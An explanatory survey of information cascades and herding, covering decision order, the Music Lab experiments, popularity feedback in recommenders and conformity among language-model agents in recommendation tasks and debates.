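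Information is lost when reviewers pass on their decisions without the signals behind them. Bikhchandani and colleagues compare a sequence in which people see earlier actions with one in which they see earlier signals. The two give the same results until a cascade begins. After that, people who see only actions keep repeating the same choice, even though they could still switch if they saw the signals.

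For example, suppose the first two signals favour a loan and the next three are against it. If reviewers see only earlier verdicts, all five approve. If they see earlier signals, reviewer 3 still approves, because the evidence is two to one in favour, but later reviewers can now see reviewer 3's unfavourable signal. Reviewer 4 has two signals each way, follows the latest and rejects the loan. Reviewer 5 has three signals against and two in favour, and also rejects it.

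Trying harder to be right does not help reviewers who see only earlier verdicts. Once two people have approved, a reviewer with an unfavourable signal has a 70% chance of being right by copying them and a 30% chance by dissenting. Copying is the better choice for that reviewer, but it hides the unfavourable signal from later reviewers.

It would also help if each reviewer gave a more detailed verdict, such as a probability, because the next reviewer could usually work out the signal behind it. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite a 1991 result by Lee that behaviour generally converges on the correct action when people can choose from a continuous range. Banerjee's model also has a continuous range, but they attribute its herds on the wrong action to its unusual payoffs, which give nothing for a choice that is almost correct.

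### Why long herds are fragile

An information cascade does not grow stronger as more people join, whereas other kinds of conformity tend to. Everyone after the first few people is copying, so the choices of a million people may be based on only two signals.

If reviewers break ties by following their private signals, one public signal as accurate as a private one is enough to interrupt a cascade. Suppose both kinds of signal are 70% accurate (p = 0.7), the herd favours a loan, and a public report opposes it. A reviewer with an unfavourable private signal then faces even odds and follows that signal, so verdicts carry information again. If reviewers break ties by coin flip, a lead of two verdicts is weaker evidence, worth odds of about 3 to 1 at p = 0.7, and a public report that is right only 57% of the time can interrupt the cascade.

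Bikhchandani and colleagues describe a possible cascade in a New Mexico village, where 84 farmers could choose a new hybrid corn that yielded three times as much as the old seed. The share growing it rose from zero in 1945 to 60% in 1947, then fell to 3% by 1949 because the villagers had decided that the corn tasted worse. The fast reversal fits the cascade model, but the farmers could also taste the corn for themselves, so the case doesn't show that they ignored private evidence.

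A herd that forms after an interruption may still be wrong, since the next few signals may also mislead. Repeated public evidence makes a correct cascade more likely in the long run. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated how often a sequence with 75% accurate signals would be in a correct cascade by the 1,000th person. The figure was 81% without public signals, 86% with an average of one public signal per 1,000 people, and 98% with an average of ten.

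Public evidence can do harm if it is released before anyone has decided. If a report with 71% accuracy comes out first, every reviewer with a 70% signal does best to copy it. Reviewer 1 gains one percentage point, but the whole line stays at 71% instead of reaching 84%. Once a cascade has begun, new public evidence can't suppress any information, because the verdicts no longer contain any.

### Bounded and unbounded signals

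A reviewer's signal in this model never moves the odds by more than a factor of 2.3, so no single signal can overturn a herd with odds of 5.4 to 1 in its favour. Economists call such signals bounded. Bikhchandani and colleagues proved that cascades are almost certain to start eventually in a wider class of models, which allow any finite number of signal values as long as none is conclusive.

Signals are unbounded if there is no limit to how strong they can be. Lu, Chong and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling Asymptotic Truth Learning in a Social Network*, credit Smith and Sørensen (2000) with the main result, which is that the chance that the nth person is right approaches 1 as the sequence grows if signals are unbounded, but not if they are bounded.

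A reviewer can always come along with evidence strong enough to break from the herd. Suppose the earlier verdicts give odds of 1,000 to 1 in favor of a loan, and the next reviewer finds evidence of 2,000 to 1 against it. That reviewer rejects the loan, and later reviewers can infer that the evidence was very strong. Such evidence turns up more often against wrong herds than against correct ones. Even an approval carries a little information, because it shows that the reviewer found nothing strong enough to reject the loan.

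This result concerns very long sequences. If one reviewer in 1,000 gets evidence strong enough to overturn a wrong herd, the herd lasts for about 1,000 reviewers on average. A ten-stage pipeline would usually finish long before such a reviewer appeared.

### Who should speak first

So far we have assumed that everyone is equally accurate, so the outcome depended on the order of the signals, not on who received them. If people differ in accuracy, a group can improve its decisions by choosing the order in which they speak.

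In the two-option model, letting the best-informed person go first is the worst choice, because everyone else then copies that person. Bikhchandani and colleagues showed that later people are better off if the first speaker is slightly less accurate than the rest. For example, if everyone else is right 70% of the time, a first speaker with 71% accuracy produces a herd that is right 71% of the time. If the first speaker's accuracy is 69%, the second person has a reason to use their own private evidence, and the eventual herd is right about 80% of the time.

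They suggest that ordering people from least to most accurate may be best. Suppose three reviewers are right 70%, 72% and 74% of the time, and the last verdict is final. In ascending order, the second reviewer always follows their own private evidence, because it is stronger than the first reviewer's. The third copies the first two if they agree and otherwise follows their own evidence. The result is the same as a majority vote, which is right 81% of the time. If the most accurate reviewer goes first, the other two copy that verdict, and the panel is right 74% of the time.

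Of the six possible orders, the three in which the second speaker is more accurate than the first all reach 81%, and the other three reach 74%. So the speakers don't have to be in fully ascending order of accuracy to reach 81%.

Putting an accurate person late in the line also lets the group recover from a wrong herd. A reviewer with 90% accuracy has evidence with odds of 9 to 1, which outweighs the 5.4 to 1 odds behind a herd of people with 70% accuracy. If this reviewer dissents, the next one has a reason to consider their own private evidence instead of copying the herd.

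Bikhchandani and colleagues doubt that less-informed people would decide first unless a rule required it. Everyone prefers to let others go first, but the best-informed person gains least from waiting and so tends to decide early if delay has a disadvantage. Some institutions impose the opposite order. In many military courts, for example, the lowest-ranking officer votes first.

### Letting the first few decide alone

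A group can also have its first few members decide without seeing each other's verdicts, then reveal those verdicts to the next person. Economists call these early members guinea pigs. Each of their verdicts reflects private evidence, so the next person can combine them as independent signals.

With ten guinea pigs and signals that are right 70% of the time, reviewer 11 has 11 independent signals and is right 92% of the time. The herd that eventually forms is right slightly more often, 94% of the time, because if the first ten verdicts are evenly split, reviewer 11's verdict reflects their own signal and later reviewers can learn from it.

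The guinea pigs are still only 70% accurate, so adding more of them can lower the group's average accuracy. In a group of 100, the average is about 84% without any guinea pigs and 91% with ten. It peaks at just over 92% with 16 to 18 and falls to 90% with 30. If only the last verdict matters, as in many pipelines, adding independent early judgements makes the result more reliable without this trade-off, though each one still takes time or money.

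### Orders on a network

In a network, each member sees only its neighbors' earlier verdicts. Lu and colleagues looked for decision orders that let such a network learn, meaning that the average share of correct members approaches 100% as the network grows.

A random order doesn't achieve this if members have few neighbours. A member with four neighbours has a one in five chance of deciding before all of them, in which case it has only its own signal. If every member has four neighbours and signals are 70% accurate, average accuracy can't exceed 94%, even if every member that decides after at least one neighbour is right.

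A group in which everyone sees everyone has the opposite problem. Like the line of loan reviewers, it can follow two wrong verdicts forever. Rearranging the members doesn't help, because they are equally accurate and have the same connections.

Between these extremes, Lu and colleagues found a simple condition under which a good order exists. The network must contain a member with many neighbours who aren't connected to each other, and nearly everyone else must remain connected to that member when those neighbours are removed. The order then has three steps:

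1. The unconnected neighbours decide first, using only their own signals.
2. The member they share decides next, combining their verdicts with its own signal.
3. The decisions spread outwards, so that everyone else has at least one well-informed neighbour to follow.

With 50 such neighbours and signals that are each right 70% of the time, the central member is right more than 99% of the time. Members who reason correctly from the network and the order of decisions are right at least as often as any neighbour who decided earlier, because they could always copy that neighbour. Members who simply follow the majority of the verdicts they see can do worse, because several poorly informed neighbours may outvote a well-informed one.

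A network can also learn when each person has only a few connections. In a tree, the people at the bottom decide first. Each person above them sees two independent verdicts, copies them if they agree and follows a private signal if they don't. If the level below has accuracy a, the next level has accuracy

a² + 2pa(1 − a)

With p = 0.7, accuracy rises from 70% at the bottom level to 78%, 85%, 90% and 94% at the next four. These five levels take 31 people, who would reach only 84% in a line where each saw all the earlier verdicts. Lu and colleagues used overlapping trees of this kind to build a whole network that learns.

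They also simulated three orders on an email network of 1,133 people and on two artificial networks of similar size and density. One had random links, and in the other, newcomers were more likely to link to well-connected members. Signals were 70% accurate, and everyone followed the majority of their own signal and their neighbours' verdicts. The "two neighbours" order starts around a randomly chosen person and then moves to people with at least two neighbours who have decided. The "well-informed hubs" order starts with unconnected neighbours of the two best-connected people, then moves to those two, and then to people who mostly see well-informed neighbours. The table gives average accuracy over 300 runs.

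| Order | Email network | Random links | Links to popular members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 84.1% | 87.9% | 87.8% |
| Two neighbours | 87.2% | 94.4% | 85.4% |
| Well-informed hubs | 91.6% | 96.3% | 93.3% |

The hub order did best on all three networks. The simpler designed order did worse than a random order on the third, so a designed order isn't always an improvement. Some runs also went very badly, which the averages don't show. On the email network, the hub order's median accuracy was close to 100%, but an unlucky start could spread the wrong answer widely.

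Finding the best order is difficult in general. Even 20 people can be ordered in more than two billion billion ways. Úradník, Wang and Gao (2025), in *Maximizing Truth Learning in a Social Network is NP-hard*, proved that deciding whether any order reaches a given average accuracy is NP-hard. This means that a fast method for every network would also give fast solutions to a large class of difficult problems, which most computer scientists think is impossible.

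The proof translates a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle is to determine whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions. For each value, the network contains two people who can see each other and a third whom both can see. The order in which the two decide represents true or false, because the one who decides later is more accurate (about 74% against 70%, when each person's private signal is right 70% of the time). Other groups of people represent the conditions and are more accurate when the order satisfies them. Anyone who finds the best order for the network can therefore tell whether the puzzle has a solution.

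Úradník and colleagues proved the result both for people who reason perfectly and for people who follow the majority. They also showed that no efficient method can get arbitrarily close to the best accuracy unless those difficult problems can also be solved efficiently. These are worst-case results, and small systems can avoid the difficulty. A pipeline with five reviewers that can go in any order has only 120 orders, so its designers could test them all.

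### Designed orders can be fragile

A decision order that works well can fail after a small change, even one that seems like an improvement. Guo, Xiong and Gao (2026), in *Robust Sequential Learning in Random Order Networks*, built a network that stops learning when everyone's private signals become more accurate.

In their example, four people decide independently. A fifth, V, combines their verdicts with a private signal, so V is as accurate as a majority vote of five. A large group of scouts decides next. Each scout sees V's verdict, a private signal, and the verdict of one helper who decided alone. A collector then sees all the scouts' verdicts but not V's, and everyone else follows the collector.

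A scout departs from V's verdict only if its private signal and the helper's verdict both oppose V's verdict and together outweigh it. When signals are 78% accurate, the two together do outweigh it, so the scouts' verdicts contain new evidence and the collector's accuracy approaches 100% as the number of scouts grows. When signals are more than about 79% accurate, V's verdict outweighs the two, and every scout copies V. With 80% signals, the collector's accuracy therefore stays at 94%, the accuracy of V alone, even with hundreds of scouts.

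Each scout is right to copy V, just as each loan reviewer was right to follow the earlier reviewers. But more accurate signals don't always cause this problem. Guo and colleagues also built a network that learns only when signal accuracy is above the same threshold, so designers would need to check their particular arrangement at the accuracy they expect.

Networks that learn under random orders are more robust to losing members. Guo and colleagues proved that if a member is wrong with probability ε when the order is random, removing k other members raises this to at most (k + 1)ε. A member with a 1% error rate would be wrong at most 5% of the time after four removals. This is because a random order places the member before all four of them one time in five. If it were wrong more than 5% of the time in those cases, they alone would push its average error rate above 1%.

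This protection can depend on a small number of hubs. Suppose a network has 20 hubs and 1,000 ordinary members, and each ordinary member is connected only to the hubs. If the members decide in random order, an average of about 48 ordinary members decide before the first hub, which can then combine their independent verdicts. The network works well, but removing the 20 hubs would leave every ordinary member with nobody to learn from.

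Guo and colleagues also found a way to get reliable answers from a group in which everyone sees everyone. They keep all the existing connections and attach guinea pigs to some members, with each guinea pig connected to only one member. Even in a random order, many of the guinea pigs decide before the member they are attached to, who can then combine their verdicts and pass a reliable answer to the rest. The number of guinea pigs has to grow with the group, but it can grow slowly enough that they become a negligible share of it.

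### Experiments with people

These results mostly assume that people draw the right conclusions from each other's choices. Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt published the best-known laboratory test of this assumption in 1997. One urn held two balls marked "a" and one ball marked "b", and a second urn held the opposite mix. In each round, the experimenters picked an urn at random. Participants took turns drawing a ball in private and then announcing which urn they thought had been picked. A ball's label matched the urn's majority two times in three. Under the model, herds should therefore be right 80% of the time if people break ties by following their own draws.

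Cascades formed in 41 of the 56 rounds in which the draws made one possible, and some settled on the wrong urn. Hung and Plott (2001), in *Information Cascades*, replicated the experiment and also observed substantial cascades in a version that rewarded people for agreeing with others.

A participant who agrees with earlier choices isn't necessarily copying them, because the participant's private signal may point the same way. Cases where the signal and the earlier choices conflict are more informative. *Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (Weizsäcker, 2010) pooled data from 13 experiments to examine these conflicts. When following others was the better choice, participants failed to do so in most cases. On average, they went against their own signal only if the odds that it was wrong were above 2 to 1, although anything above even odds should have been enough.

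In an earlier version of the study, Weizsäcker reported that participants earned 53% of the possible payoff when they should have followed others, which is hardly better than guessing.

Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, found a smaller bias. Their data covered 30,683 decisions by 2,948 participants and overlapped with Weizsäcker's by about 95%. They objected to how Weizsäcker calculated the better choice. He estimated the signals' accuracy from how often they were right in the data, although the experimenters had told participants the true accuracy. In small samples, the estimated and true accuracy can differ substantially.

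To show the effect, Ziegelmeyer and colleagues applied the original method to simulated players who judged the odds correctly but sometimes chose the worse option. The method made even these players look too attached to their own signals. When the researchers used the true accuracies for the real participants, the results changed as follows.

| When following others was the better choice | Weizsäcker | Ziegelmeyer and colleagues |
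|---|---|---|
| Share of participants' choices that followed others | 44% | 60% |
| Chance of being wrong at which half of them gave up their own signal | 68% | 61% |

A 61% chance of being wrong is odds of about 1.6 to 1, so participants still trusted their own signals too much, but less than the original study suggested. Their mistakes also cost participants little, since they earned 87% of what the best choice would have paid when they should have followed others, and 93% when they should have followed their own signal.

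The bias can even help the group. Suppose signals are 60% accurate and people demand odds of 2 to 1 before they go against their own signal. When one option leads by two choices, a person whose signal favors the other option faces odds of only 1.5 to 1 against it, so people keep using their own signals until the lead reaches three. If everyone understands this, the herd is right 77% of the time, compared with 69% when people copy as soon as the odds favor copying. A person who holds out against a lead of two has only a 40% chance of being right, but their choice gives everyone later in line one more piece of evidence.

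## Popularity feedback in recommendation

In the loan example, each reviewer saw every earlier verdict and tried to find the one correct answer. Music app users usually see only a summary of earlier choices, such as a chart or a download count, and have no correct song to find, but a similar loop can still form. If the first few listeners happen to download the same song, its count goes up and the app moves it higher in the list. Later listeners are then more likely to notice the song and expect it to be good, so more of them download it and its count goes up again.

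A song's popularity count and its position in a list influence listeners separately. Listeners may take a high count as a sign that the song is worth trying, and they are more likely to see a song placed high in the list.

### The Pólya urn

The standard formal model of this loop is the Pólya urn. An urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another ball of the same colour, and repeats this many times. If each colour stands for a song and each ball for a past download, each new listener picks a song with a probability equal to its current share of the downloads.

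The chance of drawing two reds in a row at the start is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. The chance of two blues is also 1/3, which leaves 1/3 for one of each. The pattern continues with more draws:

P(k reds in n draws) = 1 / (n + 1), for every k from 0 to n

The share of red balls eventually settles at a value between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. In one run out of five, one colour ends up with more than 90% of the balls, although neither colour is better.

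Early draws matter most because the urn still holds few balls. If 9 of 12 balls are red, the final share of red will be 75% on average, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points. With 900 red balls out of 1,200, the average is the same but the standard deviation is about 1 point.

### When popularity corrects itself

The urn leaves out the listeners' own tastes. Suppose that they give popularity a weight s and their own taste the rest:

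P(next listener picks A) = (1 − s) × (A's share when people choose independently) + s × (A's current share)

When s = 0, everyone chooses independently, and when s = 1, the process is a Pólya urn. For any value in between, A's share drifts back towards the level it would have if everyone chose independently. This is self-correction, in which a sequence moves back towards the answer that independent judgement would give.

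In *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, the sociologist Arnout van de Rijt (2019) gives a general condition for a group to lock in on an inferior option. The next person's chance of choosing that option must be at least as high as its current share. An information cascade easily meets this condition because everyone copies earlier choices. The urn model just meets it, since the chance always equals the current share.

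In his example, 15% of people would choose option A independently, but by chance 95% of the early choosers picked it. If the next group's choices fall halfway between its own preference and the share it sees, 55% choose A. If the two groups are the same size, A's overall share is now 75%, so 45% of the third group choose A. A still leads overall, but most new choosers no longer pick it.

Correction can be very slow. Under the formula above, when the number of choices grows from n₀ to n, the expected gap between A's share and its independent level shrinks by a factor of

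(n₀ / n)^(1 − s)

Halving the gap takes four times as many choices when s = 0.5 and about a thousand times as many when s = 0.9. A researcher running a short experiment could easily mistake such slow correction for lock-in.

### Music Lab

In real markets, we see only one history, so we can't tell whether a hit would succeed again if history were rerun. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) addressed this problem in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* by running several histories at once. They built a website, Music Lab, where 14,341 people could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download them for free.

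The site assigned about a fifth of the visitors to an independent group, which saw no download counts. It divided the rest among eight separate "worlds" of about 700 people each. Visitors saw how often earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song, with all counts starting at zero. A song's share of downloads in the independent group served as the measure of its quality, or appeal.

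In the first experiment, the songs appeared in a grid, in a random order for each visitor, so the download counts were the only sign of popularity. In the second, they appeared in a single column with the most downloaded song at the top.

Salganik and colleagues measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all songs have the same share of downloads and close to 1 when one song has them all. They measured unpredictability by comparing each song's share in every pair of worlds:

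unpredictability = average difference in a song's share between two worlds, over all 28 pairs of worlds and all 48 songs

As a baseline, they repeatedly split the independent group at random into two halves and compared the halves. Two groups will differ a little by chance, so this serves the same purpose as repeating one order when measuring a flip rate.

In both experiments, songs' success was more unequal and less predictable in the worlds with visible counts than in the independent group, and both effects were larger in the second experiment. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

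Differences between the two experiments are harder to interpret than differences within each. The second experiment recruited different visitors (74% were women, against 36% in the first), although Salganik and colleagues doubt that this mattered much. Sorting the list also gave popular songs both better positions and higher counts. *Social influence leads to the formation of diverse local trends* (2021) reviews follow-up experiments that tried to separate the effects of position and social influence. In one of them, Hogg and Lerman found that position had twice the effect of social influence.

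### Signs of correction

Van de Rijt later reanalysed the Music Lab data to see whether the song rankings in each world self-corrected over time. He split each world's downloads into an earlier and a later half and compared each half's song ranking with the independent group's ranking. The later half matched more closely in 15 of the 16 worlds.

In the first experiment, the average rank correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.78. Random samples from the independent group reached only 0.79 in the second half, so there was almost nothing left to correct. In the second experiment, the correlation rose from 0.57 to 0.66, compared with a corresponding benchmark of 0.75. Van de Rijt's description of correction as close to complete in both experiments fits the first better than the second.

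He suggests that the worlds started wrong because 48 songs were too many to try. Early visitors sampled a few at random and often missed the best ones, while later visitors could use the counts to find songs that others had liked. The counts therefore made some early errors persist but also helped people find good songs.

In *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts (2008) ran an experiment with 12,207 participants and inverted the song chart partway through, so that the least popular song appeared to be the most popular. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. However, van de Rijt found that in all 20 pairs of songs where the swap had favoured the worse song, the better one was gaining ground by the end. In both inverted worlds, later visitors downloaded the original top song more often than the original bottom song, by 75 to 74 in one and 99 to 58 in the other.

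He also ran a new experiment with seven choices between two options, such as two pieces of music or two election candidates, and kept it going until the shares settled. He gave the less appealing options an early lead. In every trial, the option that people preferred when choosing independently finished ahead.

These results depend on people being able to see the unpopular options. Van de Rijt explicitly excludes cases where limited shelf space or media attention hides them. A recommender that shows ten items out of a million is such a case, because users can't choose a good song if they aren't shown it.

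### Music Lab with language models

In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) repeated the design with language models in place of people. They tested 13 models, using 12,960 agents per model and 168,480 in total. For each model, they put 1,440 agents in an independent world and split the rest evenly among 16 smaller worlds, with 720 in each. Half of the smaller worlds had "weak influence" and the other half had "strong influence".

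The agents chose among 48 new songs made with Suno, a music generator, so the models could not have learned the songs' popularity in training. Each agent had an invented age, gender, country and taste in music. It first chose four of the 48 titles, then read those songs' lyrics, without hearing any audio, and decided whether to recommend each one. Every recommendation raised that song's count before the next agent's turn.

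Under weak influence, agents saw the songs in random order, with the counts next to the titles. Under strong influence, they saw the songs ranked from most to least recommended, and the prompt explained this. In both cases, agents saw the counts at both stages, so popularity could affect which songs an agent read and then how it judged them.

To measure how far each world moved from independent choice, Hashemi and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

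D = Σ p log (p / q)

Here p is a song's share of recommendations in the world with visible counts, q is its share in the independent world, and the sum covers all 48 songs. The result is 0 if every song has the same share in both worlds.

All 13 models moved away from their independent choices under both kinds of influence. The average divergence was about nine times the human figure under weak influence and four times under strong influence. Under strong influence, the eight models that answered without first writing out a chain of reasoning averaged 1.62, and the five reasoning models diverged less than a third as far. With natural logarithms, a world would score about 1.62 if its agents stopped recommending songs that together had received 80% of the independent recommendations and kept the others in proportion.

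The worlds also differed greatly. For the non-reasoning models under strong influence, a song's share differed by an average of 2.9 percentage points between two worlds, although the average song had a share of only 2.1%. To make two such worlds match, about 70% of one world's recommendations would have to go to different songs, compared with about 7% for two random halves of the independent world. Most of the result therefore came from each world's own history.

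Under strong influence, three reasoning models (GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6) were slightly more predictable than people. Strong influence raised the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, by 0.31 among people, 0.44 among non-reasoning models and 0.19 among reasoning models. But the reasoning models' choices were already much more unequal before they saw any counts.

### The pull of the first 30 agents

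Hashemi and colleagues also tested whether the first 30 agents in a world set the pattern for the rest. The table shows two correlations, where 1 is a perfect match. The first is between songs' shares in the influenced worlds and their shares in the independent world. The second is between songs' shares among the first 30 agents and their shares among all later agents in the same world.

| Population | Weak: match with independent choice | Weak: first 30 and later agents | Strong: match with independent choice | Strong: first 30 and later agents |
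|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Music Lab) | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| Reasoning models, average | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Non-reasoning models, average | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| GPT-5 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.12 | over 0.99 |

Under strong influence, the first 30 agents' choices predicted later popularity better than independent choices did for every model. The effect was most extreme for Gemma 3 4B, the weakest model in the study. Its later agents almost exactly reproduced the choices of the first 4%, which were only weakly related to what the model would have chosen independently.

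The low human figure of 0.32 partly reflects a smaller sample of choices. The first 30 people in a Music Lab world made about 36 downloads among 48 songs, whereas 30 agents could make up to 120 recommendations. Even if social influence were equally strong in both groups, so few downloads would predict later ones less well.

### Stronger models and self-correction

Models with higher scores on a general capability index followed the crowd less. Under strong influence, the rank correlation between score and divergence was −0.85. These results can't separate the effect of reasoning from that of general capability, because the reasoning models also scored much higher on average (32 against 11). Reasoning alone may not be enough, since GPT-5 nano, a reasoning model with a low score, diverged more than some non-reasoning models. Hashemi and colleagues expect models to become less susceptible on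 simple tasks like this one as they improve.

Self-correction was much less reliable among the models than among people. Hashemi and colleagues compared the earlier and later halves of each world, as van de Rijt did. For people, the correlation with independent choice rose by an average of 0.14 under weak influence and 0.09 under strong influence. For the models, it rose in some worlds and fell in others, and the average change under strong influence was close to zero. The model worlds might still have corrected themselves with more than 720 agents, especially if correction slows as sharply as the formula above implies.

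When Hashemi and colleagues made the models' answers less random by lowering the sampling temperature from 1.0 to 0.7, the average divergence of the non-reasoning models rose slightly, from 1.62 to 1.75. Letting agents read 12 songs instead of four reduced the average divergence of all 13 models from 1.19 to 0.75, but unpredictability fell by only about a sixth. A longer shortlist therefore weakens the loop without removing it.

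The comparison with people is rough because nobody has run the same task with human participants. People in Music Lab listened to songs and chose how many to try, while the agents read lyrics and always picked four. People also had a much stronger preference for songs near the top of a list, even when the order was random, so they may have been responding partly to position when the list was sorted. Most models showed almost no such preference in the independent world, and they still followed the counts when the order was random.

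Each population also consisted of copies of a single model. The copies played invented listeners with different tastes, but they shared the same training and tendencies. A population of different models might or might not correct itself more easily.

Finally, the task was a matter of taste. The agents moved away from what they would have chosen alone, but there was no right answer to move away from, as there is when a pipeline checks a loan or a medical claim. The prompt asked whether they would recommend a song to others, so giving some weight to its popularity was not obviously a mistake. The experiment is good evidence that visible counts can make the outcome depend on early choices, but weaker evidence about how often the counts would lead models to a wrong answer.

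### Recommenders that learn from their own output

A recommender can also create a feedback loop through its training data. Suppose an app lists two songs, and listeners would choose A over B 55% of the time if the positions were equal (odds of 1.22 to 1). Suppose the app gives the top place to the song with more downloads, and that place multiplies a song's odds by 1.5. If B takes an early lead, A's odds fall to 1.22 / 1.5 = 0.81 to 1, so B gets 55% of new downloads and tends to stay on top.

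If listeners preferred A by 2 to 1, A would get 57% of the downloads even in second place and would soon overtake B. In this example, the less appealing song keeps its lead only if the advantage of being in first place is larger than the difference in appeal.

A new model trained on these downloads would score B higher because it was downloaded more often, and would recommend it more. The app could avoid this by recording each song's position and correcting for it, or by showing some listeners the songs in random order.

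Researchers simulated this kind of retraining before language models became common in recommendation. Hashemi and colleagues cite Chaney and colleagues (2018), who found that such loops made people's choices more alike and less useful to them, and Mansoury and colleagues (2020), who found that the loops amplified popularity bias. Simulations can show how a loop might work, but its strength in a real service depends on how users respond. The language-model experiment needed no retraining, since the models stayed the same and only the counts changed.

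Results can be predictable even with popularity feedback. *On the Optimality and Predictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence* (2015) analyses a mathematical model of Music Lab in which the site ranks songs by quality instead of downloads. In that model, social influence helps good songs become hits, and the outcome is predictable. Ranking by quality is difficult in practice because the site must first estimate it, preferably from choices that popularity has not already influenced.

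### Shuffling a user's history

Some recommenders also use the order of a person's past choices to predict the next item, which is called sequential recommendation. For example, someone who has bought a tent and then a sleeping bag may want a camping stove next. If the order carries useful information, a model should do worse when researchers shuffle the history.

Klenitskiy, Volodkevich and colleagues (2024), in *Does It Look Sequential?*, tried this on 15 widely used data sets. They trained models on histories in their real order, then tested them on both real and shuffled histories. Their accuracy score is higher when the true next item appears nearer the top of a list of ten recommendations. They also measured how much the lists produced from the real and shuffled histories overlapped. The table shows some of the results for SASRec, a neural network designed to predict the next item in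 a history, and gives the overlap as an approximate number of items.

| Data set | Change in accuracy after shuffling | Items in both lists, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 30Music (music) | −92% | 2 |
| MovieLens-20M (films) | −61% | 2 |
| Beauty (Amazon products) | −43% | 4 |
| Steam (games) | −12% | 7 |
| RetailRocket (online shop) | −2% | 6 |
| Yelp (local businesses) | +5% | 5 |

Klenitskiy and colleagues conclude that five of the 15 data sets, including the last three in the table, have little sequential structure. Shuffling still replaced about half of the recommendations on Yelp, though accuracy hardly changed. The true next item appeared in the list only about 4% of the time, so most replacements swapped one wrong guess for another.

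A big drop can occur even when people's choices had no meaningful order. *Widespread Flaws in Offline Evaluation of Recommender Systems* (2023) found that the sequential patterns in MovieLens10M, an earlier collection from the same film site, were artifacts of identical timestamps and the way the data had been sorted. The size of the drop also depends on which users are included. When Klenitskiy and colleagues included people with very short histories, the drop on a data set of Amazon games shrank from 38% to 6%.

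Much of the useful information may be in the latest item alone. *Markovian Pre-Trained Transformer for Next-Item Recommendation* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared shuffling all the items with shuffling all but the last. Across three models and seven data sets, shuffling only the earlier items made no statistically significant difference to accuracy, whereas moving the last item usually reduced it.

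Petrov, Chandar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sequential Recommendation Benchmarks Really Require Higher-Order Sequence Modelling?*, reached a related conclusion by building simpler models. In one of them, each past item adds its own evidence about what comes next, and recent items count for more:

score of a candidate = Σ (weight for recency) × log P(candidate | past item) + a term for popularity

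If all the weights were equal, the order of the history would not affect the score, just as the order of independent evidence does not affect a Bayesian's conclusion. The better of two such models beat a more complex neural network by 15% to 38% on three Amazon data sets and by 4% on a small MovieLens set, but lost by 27% on MovieLens-20M. On most of these tests, then, a model needs information about which items are recent but gains little from learning more complicated sequences.

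### Language models as recommenders

Language models seem to make less use of order than SASRec does. In *Lost in Sequence*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained four language-model recommenders on real histories and again on shuffled ones, then tested both versions on real histories. On three Amazon datasets, SASRec lost between 4% and 8% of its accuracy when trained on shuffled histories. The change for the language-model recommenders ranged from a 3% loss to a 9% gain.

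Kim and colleagues then trained a language model to reproduce SASRec's internal summary of each user. The new model was more accurate than the other four, and its accuracy fell 5% to 7% when it was trained on shuffled histories. It was more sensitive to shuffling apparently because it had learned to use the order. Some sensitivity to order is desirable in a recommender if the order reflects a real change in what someone wants.

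*Reasoning to Rank* (2026) tested a language-model recommender that writes out its reasons before it scores an item. Shuffling video game buyers' histories left its average accuracy close to the original, but its performance varied much more than that of SASRec and another conventional model. The real order did not always give the best results. Because the model reads the history as text, a different order can lead it to write different reasons and give a different score, even when the change is unrelated to the user's taste.

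## Speaking order and conformity among language-model agents

The agents in the Music Lab replication saw only how many others had recommended a song. In a multi-agent debate, language models read each other's answers and reasons and can then revise their own. Developers use debates hoping the agents will catch each other's mistakes.

In a sequential debate, agents take turns answering a question, and each reads the transcript so far before it replies. They speak in the same order every round, and a majority vote on their last answers decides the result. A debate with three agents and four rounds has twelve turns, but only the first is independent, so the transcript never shows what the other two agents would have answered alone.

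### The strong agent first or last

Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026), in *When Order Matters*, tested whether speaking order changes the result of such debates. Each team had one stronger model and two copies of a weaker one. They built ten weak–strong pairs from seven models, and the strong model was always Gemini 2.5 Flash or Gemini 3 Flash. Every team debated 798 multiple-choice questions from four benchmarks, once with the strong model speaking first and once with it speaking last.

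Besides accuracy, the study measured the strong agent's influence, defined as the share of debates that ended with its answer. This share counts only questions on which the strong and weak models gave different answers when working alone and the debate ended with one of those two answers. About 45% of the questions met both conditions.

| Benchmark | Accuracy, strong first | Accuracy, strong last | Influence, strong first | Influence, strong last |
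|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 75.0% | 73.9% | 82% | 63% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 60.7% | 58.6% | 75% | 54% |
| SuperGPQA (285 graduate disciplines) | 54.0% | 49.3% | 81% | 45% |
| AQuA-RAT (algebra) | 85.5% | 84.0% | 81% | 73% |
| Average | 68.8% | 66.4% | 80% | 59% |

In all 40 combinations of model pair and benchmark, the strong agent had more influence when it spoke first. Accuracy was higher when the strong agent spoke first in 30 combinations, lower in eight and the same in two.

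Speaking order changed influence by 21 percentage points but accuracy by only 2.3. A 21-point shift on 45% of the questions amounts to about 9% of all questions, so order must have changed at least roughly that many final answers. Accuracy moved so little because many of these changes replaced one wrong answer with another, or a right answer with a wrong one.

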